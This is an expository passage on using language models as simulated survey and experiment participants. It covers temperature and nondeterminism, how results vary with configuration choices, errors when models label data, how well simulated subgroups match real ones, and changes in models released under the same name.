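If the less likely of two answers has a 2% chance at temperature 1, the gap between their logits is about 3.9, and doubling the temperature raises the chance to 12.5%. If the gap is 10, the chance at temperature 1 is about 1 in 22,000. Doubling the temperature raises it to only 0.7%, or about seven answers in 1,000 runs.

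Brousse and Radpour (2026) seem to have found a gap of this kind in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*. They asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate someone's ability on a five-point scale from sentences containing "even" or "only". Saying that only Mike can bake a cake, for example, suggests that Mike is good at it. People gave the "only" sentences an average of 4.31. The model gave them a 5 every time, across 30 sentences, four layouts of the scale and 20 runs of each. In a follow-up with some of the sentences, its ratings stayed highly stable from temperature 0 to 2. Brousse and Radpour conclude that variation among runs is noise around one fixed judgement, while variation among people reflects real differences in how they interpret a sentence.

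Even where temperature has a large effect, it can't make the model favor the answer most people choose if the model favors another, because it never changes the ranking of the options. In Many Labs 2, only 32% of people would go to a distant store for a discount on an expensive item, but GPT-3.5 chose to go in every run. If the answer is a single draw between two options, no temperature can bring the model's figure below 50%. One temperature also applies to all the questions in a study, although people nearly agree on some and split evenly on others.

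People's answers to different questions are also correlated. Someone who is happy with their relationship tends to be happier with life as a whole, but across Park and colleagues' runs, the correlation between these two answers was negative. Temperature adds randomness to each token separately, and there is no reason for this to produce the correlations that come from people having different lives and personalities.

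A run can behave more like a consistent individual if its prompt includes its earlier answers. In one of Marks and Vollberg's conditions, the prompt included all of the simulated participant's earlier ratings, and the participants differed much more from one another. Some gave ratings that rose steadily with the amount of money, while others gave nearly the same strong rating to small and large sums. An early random choice could influence every later rating. But this shows only that the runs diverged, possibly in ways that people don't.

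When human data are available, adjusting the temperature to fit them can bring a model's answers closer to people's. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, 2025) gave 11 models nine experiments from operations management, the study of decisions such as how much stock to order. They counted an experiment as replicated if all its hypotheses held with *p* < .01. The smallest Llama model replicated one of the nine, and the two largest Qwen models replicated seven each. Across all the models, 54 of 99 attempts succeeded.

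Zhang and colleagues then compared the full range of answers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, one set of answers would have to move along the scale to match another. All 11 models differed substantially from people. For Llama 70B, differences in spread accounted for more than 70% of the distance in four experiments. When people decided how much of a high-profit product to order, for instance, their orders covered a wide range, while even strong models mostly chose a few quantities.

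Adjusting temperature and related settings such as top-p often reduced the distance considerably. In some cases, an adjusted open-weight model did as well as or better than commercial models at their default settings. Asking the model to explain its reasoning first was less reliable and mainly changed the average rather than the spread.

This is the best evidence in favour of adjusting temperature, but it is of limited use because the researcher needs human answers to find the best setting. Once the setting has been chosen to match those answers, the match is no longer an independent test. A convincing test would set the temperature using some experiments and then predict the spread of human answers in others. Fitting a model to existing data doesn't show that it can replace participants who haven't been recruited.

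Researchers also have to report the temperature, or no one can interpret the variety they found. Rodriguez and colleagues had hoped to use an existing collection of word associations from language models, but they generated new data because the collection's creators had not stated the temperature and did not supply it when asked.

### Why temperature zero can still give different answers

A prompt sent repeatedly at temperature zero often produces different texts, though in principle it should always produce the same one. The company Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

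Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, and the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

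A language model calculates each token's score by adding up a huge number of values. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides the additions differently depending on the batch size. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Other users' requests can therefore slightly change the scores in a researcher's experiment, although no information passes between the requests.

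The change is usually too small to matter, but it can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. All 1,000 Feynman texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, after the date of Feynman's birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Later near-ties split the texts further. When Thinking Machines used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. But in a speed test with a smaller model, the best version of this software took 42 seconds instead of 26, which may explain why providers don't use it by default.

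In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four open-weight models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups that differed in the type of graphics chip, the number of chips and the batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its answers to the same question had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, both standard deviations were zero.

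Nine points is the extreme case. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. On a test of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. On the competition, models that didn't reason at length also varied less, with a standard deviation of under two points.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the timing of parallel calculations on the chip. Thinking Machines disputes this, because repeating the same calculation on the same chip gives exactly the same result. It attributes the change to differences in batch size instead. A small experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) supports the idea that batch size can matter. At temperature zero, Qwen3-8B's output changed from token 58 onwards when a prompt ran in a batch of eight instead of alone. Batches of 32 and 128 gave the original text again, so the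 effect doesn't simply grow with batch size.

When a model answers a questionnaire item with one digit, rounding will rarely change the answer unless two digits are nearly tied. Rounding is more likely to change the answer to a moral dilemma that was chosen because it is close. It is also more likely to change a reasoning model's answer to any question, because the model may write thousands of tokens first and rounding can alter the text at any near-tie along the way. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that earlier work had found differences at temperature zero in the final extracted answers as well as in the text.

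One run at temperature zero does not guarantee that the model will give the same answer next time. The variation among 1,000 such runs is also a poor substitute for human diversity, because it partly reflects how busy the server was. Yuan and colleagues recommend either doing several runs at a temperature above zero and reporting the average with its uncertainty, or doing a single run at zero with 32-bit arithmetic. Only people who run the model on their own computers can choose the second option.

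### Models that fix the temperature

Much of this advice assumes that researchers can choose the temperature, but several reasoning models didn't allow this even before GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2. In 2026, Marks and Vollberg requested a temperature of 0.5 for all their models. But OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.2 accept only 1.0, and Kimi K2.5's temperature is also fixed, according to its documentation. The service that passed on the requests didn't report which temperature each model used.

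Marks and Vollberg acknowledge that this could explain some of the differences between their models. If the methods section had reported only the requested temperature of 0.5, readers would not have known that three of the nine chatbots may have run at a different one.

Researchers cannot use GPT-5.2 to repeat Saynova and colleagues' comparison of several temperatures. They can still use Park and colleagues' value of 1.0, but temperature has a different effect on that model. GPT-3.5 answered straight away, so temperature acted directly on its choice between answers. A reasoning model first writes a long text that also contains random choices, and its answer can be nearly certain by the time it finishes that text. Zhang and colleagues excluded reasoning models to keep hidden reasoning from confusing their comparison, so their findings about temperature may not apply to such models.

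Researchers who want more varied answers from these models have to vary the prompt instead, for example by describing a different person in each run. Park and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 and the trolley question, giving the model random combinations of characteristics such as age, race, religion and education. All 982 simulated people said pushing the man was impermissible.

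## Simulated survey respondents: 252 ways to run one study

Park and colleagues' simulated people all gave the same answer about the trolley, but describing a different person in each run has produced much more varied answers elsewhere. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) wrote a short first-person background for each of thousands of real US survey participants, based on that person's characteristics, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 continue each one. Researchers call the results simulated respondents or silicon samples.

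One background described a young, upper-class white man who was conservative and a strong Republican. It ended by introducing four words he would use for Democratic Party supporters, and GPT-3 supplied "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". Writing as a very liberal Democrat, GPT-3 described Republicans as "Ignorant", "Racist", "Misogynist" and "Homophobic". Argyle and colleagues then showed lists from people and from GPT-3 to 2,873 judges, who thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's.

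Argyle and colleagues argue that GPT-3 contains many different patterns of opinion, and that the right background brings out the pattern of a particular group. They also use real backgrounds to correct for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters. If *V* is a vote and *B* a background, then

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

The model supplies the first term, how people with a given background vote, and a representative survey supplies the second, how common each background is. If young people's opinions were overrepresented in the training text, this would then not bias the result, as long as the model predicted each group's votes correctly. Argyle and colleagues concluded that researchers studying US politics could confidently use GPT-3 to explore hypotheses before paying for human participants.

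An accurate total is weak evidence that the estimates for each group are accurate. Suppose that 40% of young people and 60% of old people support a policy, and that a model gives 20% and 80%. If the groups are equally large, both totals are 50%, but the model's gap between young and old is three times the real one. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, warn about errors that cancel in this way.

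### Two scales and 85 people

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested how much a simulated survey depends on the researcher's choices. The human data came from 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. Six items measured belief in a just world, the idea that people get what they deserve. On two more, participants rated their gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans, and the difference between the two ratings gave a preference score.

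Cummins simulated the same 85 people with every combination of these choices:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model and setting | Five models at temperatures 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5; four OpenAI reasoning models at low and high effort | 28 |
| Details about the person | None; age and gender; a fuller list that included education, ethnicity, income and politics | 3 |
| Items in each prompt | All eight; one scale; one item | 3 |

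That makes 28 × 3 × 3 = 252 configurations, and few readers would object to any of them in a methods section.

Among the real people, the two scores had a correlation of 0.26. Across the 232 configurations that gave a usable result, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. A researcher who used only one configuration could have reported a positive correlation between belief in a just world and racial preference, a negative one, or none. Some of the other 20 configurations gave all 85 people the same score, much as GPT-3.5 had done in the Many Labs studies, so the correlation could not be calculated.

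The most accurate configuration used GPT-3.5 at temperature 1, with the full list of details and one item per prompt. Cummins also ran it at three other temperatures:

| Temperature | Simulated correlation | Difference from the human 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 | −0.44 |

The correlation goes down, up and down again, so a researcher could not have used a trend to choose the temperature. Some of this movement may be chance, because Cummins ran each configuration only once. In a standard test that treats the rows as separate samples of 85, the difference between 0.24 and 0.00 is not significant (p = .12), but the difference between 0.24 and −0.18 is (p = .006). Random draws can't explain the full spread, though, because the 31 usable configurations at temperature 0, where such randomness is smallest, also ranged from −0.40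 to 0.78.

### Why no configuration was best at everything

Cummins also checked whether each configuration put the 85 people in the right order on each scale and whether its scores had the right distribution. The ordering was poor throughout, with the correlation between real and simulated ranks never above 0.40 for belief in a just world or 0.22 for gut feelings. The match between distributions varied more. For belief in a just world, the average distance between simulated and human scores was 0.19 of the scale's length, compared with 0.05 between two random halves of the human sample.

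A configuration can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose three people score 10, 20 and 30. A model that gives them 19, 20 and 21 ranks them correctly but shows almost no spread. If it gives them 30, 10 and 20 instead, the distribution matches but every person has the wrong score.

The correlation between two scales depends on how the model connects them. If it bases both answers on a person's politics, it may order people fairly well on each scale but link the scales far too strongly. This may be why configurations that ordered people better on belief in a just world tended to have larger errors in the correlation between the scales. (Cummins's text reports the same pattern for gut feelings, but the table shows no significant relationship.) How well a configuration matched the distribution of one scale was also not significantly related to how well it matched the distribution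 of the other.

So a researcher can't look up the best settings in an earlier article, unless that article had the same purpose and similar questions.

### Half of the human sample did little better

A sample of 85 people may be too small to estimate the correlation accurately. Cummins split the sample at random into two halves 1,000 times and used the correlation in one half to predict the correlation in the other. The median error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 when the prediction was based on the simulated samples.

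The human correlation of 0.26 has a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.45, so a simulated value of 0.10 or 0.40 could be closer to the true correlation than the human figure. A typical configuration is hardly worse than a survey of about 42 people.

Human sampling error doesn't justify the differences between configurations. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so two groups of 1,000 people would typically differ by only about 0.05. Simulating thousands more people would make each configuration's result more precise, but there is no reason to expect the results to converge. A researcher can also choose among configurations after seeing the results. At least one configuration beat the human half in 99.7% of splits, but on average only 45.4% of configurations did, and a researcher without human data can't tell which ones.

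The configuration that won most often, in 89% of its splits, was GPT-5 nano at high effort, with no details about the person and the two scales in separate prompts. Nothing should have linked a simulated person's two scores, so any correlation between them was presumably chance. The configuration could still win because a value that happens to fall near the middle of the range is hard for a noisy sample of 42 people to beat. Its success therefore doesn't show whether a model can reproduce differences between people.

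### A published result under 66 configurations

Cummins then returned to the third study by Argyle and colleagues, which used a 2016 US election survey. For each respondent, GPT-3 predicted one answer from that person's real answers to other questions, including age, education, church attendance, party and vote. Argyle and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of items was associated using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. They compared the associations in the human data with those involving GPT-3's predictions. The two sets of values correlated at 0.72, so pairs with a strong association among people mostly had one in the simulation too.

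To save money, Cummins used 500 respondents instead of about 2,400. The new configurations combined four models at various temperatures or effort levels with three layouts (the original interview, a written profile and a bulleted list). The prompt contained either all the person's other answers or a smaller set that left out party, ideology and some other political items.

Of the 66 configurations, 53 produced enough answers to analyse, and their correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The other 13 produced too few answers because models refused to guess a person's gender, age or race. When Cummins dropped those three items, all 66 were usable and the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.86.

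Not all of these choices are arbitrary. A person's party strongly predicts their vote, and Hou and Wang point out that supplying it changes the task if the real application would have only demographic details. But the reduced set can't explain the whole spread, because five of the ten best configurations used it.

The top score of 0.84 is also less impressive than it looks. Among configurations with at least 100 complete sets of answers, the highest correlation was 0.78, so the top-scoring configuration must have had fewer than 100. That configuration was GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5 with the written profile and all the other answers. In the first study, GPT-3.5 at that temperature with full details ranked only around the 27th percentile for recovering the correlation between the scales.

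Which configuration does best also depends on the measure. A high correlation means that the pattern of strong and weak associations is right, even if their sizes are wrong. In the configuration with the highest correlation, associations differed from the human ones by 0.09 on average. The original GPT-3 data differed by only 0.05, less than any of the 53 alternatives, though with a larger sample. The original result therefore holds for the configuration that produced it, but it is poor evidence that simulated respondents in general reproduce such patterns.

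### Specification curves and a second sample

Cummins recommends that researchers decide in advance what a simulated sample is for, which human data they will compare it with, and what will count as success. He also recommends that they run all the configurations they consider plausible and publish the results as a specification curve, a chart that arranges the results from lowest to highest and marks the choices that produced each one. For the first study, the curve would place the correlation of 0.24 within a range from −0.40 to 0.78 and show whether the extreme values came mainly from one model or setting.

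A specification curve covers only the choices the researcher thought of, and adding ten more settings for one model would change its shape. If 80% of configurations support a conclusion, that doesn't make the conclusion 80% likely to be true. The average simulated correlation in the first study was 0.21, close to the human value, but one success is not a good reason to trust a curve's average when no human data are available.

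Where human data exist, Cummins suggests choosing the configuration on one half of the data and testing it on the other. In the first study, the configuration that did best on the first half gave a correlation of 0.169, compared with 0.165 for the people. On the second half, it gave −0.02, compared with 0.357. With over 200 configurations and so few people, the chosen configuration had probably just matched the noise in the first half. The method worked much better in the second study, which had 500 people. The chosen configuration's correlation with the human pattern fell only from 0.877 on the first half to 0.804 on the second.

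This safeguard requires a fairly large human sample, which many researchers hoped to avoid collecting. Cummins therefore suggests that some of them put their effort into recruiting people instead.

### False findings when a model labels the data

Researchers who study real people's words and use a model only to label them have the same freedom. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. In one task, the models labelled sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. The team then used the labels to test hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones.

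For each of 2,361 hypotheses, Baumann and colleagues ran the test once with human labels and again with the labels from each configuration. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels produced one 26.3% of the time. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's missed it 31.7% of the time and reversed it 4.3% of the time. Giving equal weight to the two kinds of hypothesis, the overall error rate was

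$$\frac{26.3 + (31.7 + 4.3)}{2} \approx 31\%$$

The smallest models were wrong about 50% of the time, hardly better than the 53% that random labels would give. Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because a result just under the significance threshold can cross it after a trivial change in the labels. But errors were also common for hypotheses far from the threshold.

Those rates are for a researcher who picks a reasonable configuration and sticks with it. Someone who tried every model and prompt could find a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, and could reverse 68.3% of the real differences. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, leaving four ordinary choices open to the researcher produced false positives 60.7% of the time. The 94.4% is partly due to the number of attempts. Each task had about 90 configurations, and that many independent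 tests with a 5% false positive rate would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. The error rate of nearly one in three for a single, honest choice is therefore more worrying.

Baumann and colleagues also found that the style of the prompt, such as whether it was detailed or contained examples, accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that their analysis could explain. This is an average effect, so it is compatible with the large prompt effects in the Turing test and the moral dilemmas. Changing the prompt can still reverse the result for a particular hypothesis, and no general style of prompt prevents that.

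Human labels protected better against false positives. Using just 100 human labels and no model reduced the false positive rate to around 10%, although such a small sample misses many real differences. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their configurations in advance and report every combination they tried.

### Simulated groups and real groups

Newer tests cast doubt on the claim that a model can reproduce human subgroups. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. They were least accurate for disadvantaged groups, such as people with low incomes or no work. Depending on the topic, the models shrank or exaggerated the differences between groups. *How well synthetic samples replicate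 public opinion* (Smith, 2026), research for the Pew Research Center, found that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate group differences and made some answers look nearly universal.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured the exaggeration. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to about 67% of it in the models' answers. The study also compared four models with simple statistical baselines, such as a table of the most common answer among people with the same characteristics. On US attitudes, the models at best tied with the table. On values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the statistical baseline, and larger models did not solve the problem.

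Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, reached a similar result with 37 models and a survey of Lithuanian employees. On an index of similarity to the human data, the best model scored 0.81, a statistical model fitted to other employees scored 0.82, and the real answers of the people being simulated scored 0.89.

These statistical predictors had an advantage because they learned from real answers to the same questions. A researcher with a new question would have no such answers, so the comparisons don't prove that simulation is useless in that case. But they show that a respectable accuracy figure can mean very little without a simple alternative to compare it with.

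More information about each person can make simulated answers more accurate. Hou and Wang describe a 2026 study of 1,052 US adults by Park and colleagues, a different team from the one that tested GPT-3.5. Adding interviews and earlier survey answers raised accuracy on new questions to 72.8%, from 60.4% with demographic details alone. People who took the survey twice matched their own answers 79.5% of the time. But this method requires a long interview with each person simulated.

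Repeating a simulated survey is a poor check on its accuracy. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a project in which Jahn and colleagues generated 21 simulated datasets about plant-based meat over three weekly waves. The simulated samples could become very good at reproducing their own earlier results without matching people's equally well. Three weeks is also a short test, since a model's survey answers can change over a few months.

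The widest geographical test is *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, which simulated about 70,000 real participants from 74 countries. The models predicted six preferences, including patience, trust and willingness to take risks, from details such as age, gender and region. The match with individuals was modest but systematic, and the models reproduced many age and gender differences. The match was worse for country averages. Averaging over hundreds of people should remove much of the random error, so this suggests that the models made consistent errors about many countries. Their accuracy for a country was related to its economic development and digital infrastructure, but not to its population or number of internet users.

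The researchers ran GPT-4o mini both in local languages and entirely in English. For trust, real and simulated answers were positively correlated within 62 of the 74 countries in the local-language version but only 27 in the English version. Prompt language may not explain the whole difference, because the two versions were also about nine months apart and the local-language version had a programming error. It treated the answer "0" on the 0–10 scales as missing and repeated the question until the model gave another number.

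## New models behind an old name: reasoning errors, prime numbers and survey answers

Park and colleagues used "GPT-3.5" to mean text-davinci-003, while Strachan and colleagues used it to mean the chat model on the ChatGPT website. OpenAI has since used the name "ChatGPT" for many other models, so a published finding about ChatGPT may not hold for a later model with that name.

### Trick questions before and after ChatGPT

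The cognitive reflection test consists of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. Suppose a potato and a camera together cost $1.40, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but many people say 40 cents, which would make the potato alone cost $1.40.

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave 150 problems of this kind to people and to ten OpenAI models. They added 50 semantic illusions, questions that contain a false assumption, such as one that places Barcelona's Sagrada Família in Madrid. They used new items because the models had probably seen the published ones in training. The human group was 455 people from Prolific, who each answered four items. The researchers excluded another 45 who admitted using a language model or other help.

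| | People | Text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection problems: correct | 38% | 5% | 59% | 96% |
| Reflection problems: tempting wrong answer | 55% | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| Semantic illusions: correct | 26% | 18% | 74% | 88% |

The earliest models mostly made mistakes other than the one the questions were designed to cause, often because they couldn't interpret the questions. Davinci-003 interpreted them well enough to make the intended mistake, and made it more often than people did. The chat models mostly avoided it.

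The chat models also had a different prompt. They received the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", while the older models received the problem between the words "Question:" and "Answer:". On the reflection problems, 97% of ChatGPT-3.5's replies included some written reasoning, compared with none of davinci-003's.

Written reasoning explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly, and ChatGPT-4's fell only from 95% to 88%. Davinci-003 could do better than its first score suggested. Telling it to use algebra raised its accuracy from 5% to 28%. On problems like the one about the potato, showing it 30 solved examples raised its accuracy from 0% to 78%, although it may simply have picked up a formula (subtract one price from the other and halve the result) from the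 examples.

With this prompt, davinci-003 gave the tempting answer more often than people did, and the results from later models do not change that finding. A general claim that language models make human-like reasoning errors does not hold, however, because ChatGPT-4 made almost none on the reflection problems. The results also support the conclusion that a program which writes one token at a time need not fall for these tricks, even when it writes no reasoning first. It is less clear why the chat models improved. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that the models' training included similar problems, though they find this less likely for the semantic illusions, which vary much more.

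Model names differ between versions of the article, which could easily confuse a reader. *Machine intuition* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022), the first version, reported that "GPT-3.5" gave the tempting answer to 86.7% of the reflection problems. That model was davinci-003, which the later versions call GPT-3. In the published article, "ChatGPT-3.5" is the chat model.

The title of a June 2023 version of Hagendorff and Fabi's paper, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, also said that the errors had disappeared in GPT-4. The published title says that they disappeared in ChatGPT, which is too strong because ChatGPT still made them 15% of the time. ChatGPT's overall score was 79.5% in the June version, but the published figures work out at about 63%. Some of the problems changed between versions, and the model may have changed as well.

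### A test made only of prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using the same prompts at temperature 0.1. The study tested no people, but its tasks included opinion questions and a medical exam, which other researchers have used to compare models with people.

One task in the first version of the study was to say whether a number, such as 17,077, is prime. The prompt told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply, and Confino (2023) reported the drop in *Fortune* under a headline about ChatGPT going from 98% to 2% on a simple maths problem.

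All 500 numbers were prime, however, so the right answer was always "yes". In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. The models often listed the divisors they should check without doing the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only their default guess had changed.

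They distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do under some prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does under a particular prompt. Companies regularly train their chatbots further, and this can change a model's behaviour a great deal while leaving most of its capabilities in place.

Chen and colleagues revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. They also added new tasks and checked code in a second way.

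| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite: correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers: correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions: answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Code: passes its tests as returned | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Code: passes after removal of other text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

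(For GPT-3.5 in March, the article gives 49.6% on the prime-number test in one place and 56.8% in another.)

The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so it was right about nearly every composite but only about 2% of the primes. Its overall accuracy was 51.1%, barely above the 50% it would have got by always answering "composite".

The March version's 84% may also be weak evidence that it could test for primes. About two thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5. A model that recognised these and called every other number prime would get all the primes and about 67% of the composites right, or 84% overall. The match could be a coincidence, but it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's result. The composites they tested had no factor below 30, so the last digit was no help, and the March version called nearly all of them prime. Chen and colleagues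 checked the March version's reasoning on eight numbers and found it mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions, but that sample is too small to settle the matter.

The happy number results are better evidence that something other than a default guess had changed, because the models had to count the happy numbers in a short interval rather than answer "yes" or "no". A number is happy if you eventually reach 1 by adding up the squares of its digits and repeating this with each result. For example, 13 is happy because it gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1.

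Without the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4 scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. With it, the March version scored 83.6% and the June version only 35.2%, because the June version usually did not follow the instruction. Its replies averaged ten characters, compared with over 2,000 in March. GPT-4's response to a standard prompt had changed greatly, but a different prompt might have led the June version to write out the steps. Researchers would have to try several such prompts without success to show that the ability was gone.

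The revised code test reversed the original conclusion. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, and the automatic checker rejected answers that contained them. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the study never checked whether the code itself was correct. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the March version of GPT-4 scored 52% and the June version scored 70%.

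On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.8 points, while 27.9% of its answers changed. A new version could therefore compare with doctors about as well overall but get different questions wrong, which would matter to anyone studying whether the same questions are hard for models and doctors.

### Opinions in March, June and later

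Chen and colleagues also asked 1,506 questions from public opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them in March and 22.1% in June, when it often replied that an AI has no personal opinions. A researcher who discarded the refusals could have compared GPT-4 with people on almost all the questions in March, but on only about 330 in June.

GPT-3.5 answered nearly every question in both months, but 27% of its answers changed. Chen and colleagues ran each version twice to find out how much of this was due to chance. Answers differed between the two March runs on 2.8% of questions and between the two June runs on 7.0%, so chance explains only a small part of the 27%.

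Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found that the answers of simulated survey respondents changed over time. They gave ChatGPT the demographic and political characteristics of real participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Study. Answering as each person, ChatGPT had to rate its feelings towards 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

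ChatGPT's average ratings were close to those in the real survey, but they varied less from person to person. Regressions, which estimate how ratings depend on characteristics such as age or party, often gave significantly different results with the simulated data. Small changes in the prompt's wording changed the distribution of ratings, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period.

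A researcher who found that a chatbot's average answers were close to people's might therefore not get the same result a few months later, even with the same prompt. A likely reason is that the company had put a new model behind the same name, since GPT-3.5's opinions changed so much between March and June 2023, but the system around the model may have changed too.

Later evidence suggests that many of the problems Bisbee and colleagues found remain, even though ChatGPT has improved greatly since 2023. Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, compared six models with the World Values Survey in Argentina, China, the UK and the US. The models' average answers differed significantly from people's in 94.4% of 90 comparisons. Even small differences are significant in large samples, so a second result is more informative. In more than 86% of cases, the average of 16 randomly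 chosen people was closer to the full survey's average than the simulated average was.

The polling firm Verasight, which has a commercial interest in surveys of real people, reports in *Synthetic Sampling Report II* that switching to GPT-5 brought negligible improvement. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, it concludes that simulated samples can reproduce overall partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions, but fail on almost everything else and on subgroups. The general warning by Bisbee and colleagues has therefore held up better than their figures for ChatGPT could, because those figures depended on the prompt wording and the month of testing.

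### Prompting tricks that stopped working

Advice about prompts can also go out of date. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tested five techniques that earlier studies had reported to affect models' accuracy. They ran the tests on six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, using 750 reasoning tasks they had checked by hand.

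The best known technique is to add "Let's think step by step". An earlier study had reported an average improvement of about 36%, but Vaugrante and colleagues found an average of 0%. Neither telling the model that it was an expert nor describing the user as well or poorly educated made a significant difference. Repeating the question helped significantly only with the two Llama 3 models.

Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that the original claims were either wrong or don't generalise. The second explanation is more convincing for step-by-step reasoning, because in *Machine intuition* the same phrase raised davinci-003's accuracy on the reflection problems from 5.3% to 18%. Newer models often write out their reasoning without being asked, so the phrase helps them less. GPT-4o's replies already averaged 531 characters without it. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 often didn't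 reason unprompted and still didn't benefit from the phrase. Vaugrante and colleagues also used different tasks from the original studies and told the models to mark their final answers, which could have affected the results.

The claim about emotional prompts was doubtful from the start. The original article reported a relative improvement of 115% from adding phrases such as "This is very important to my career", but according to Vaugrante and colleagues, it emphasised the results of the best phrase. When they averaged the article's own figures over all 11 phrases, the relative improvement was only 2.58%. Such a small effect would be hard to replicate even if the model had not changed.

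### A bias that shrank in the newer model

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, compared an older and a newer model with each other and with people. The task used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. Each model read both passages and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In half of the conditions, it also gave a rating after the first passage.

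The human ratings came from an earlier study of 120 people, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people with no legal background. Bessis and colleagues collected 720 final ratings from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and another 720 from the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2.

The order of the passages should make no difference to the final rating, but everyone gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating passage came last. The table shows how much higher they were, in points on the ten-point scale:

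| | One rating | Two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

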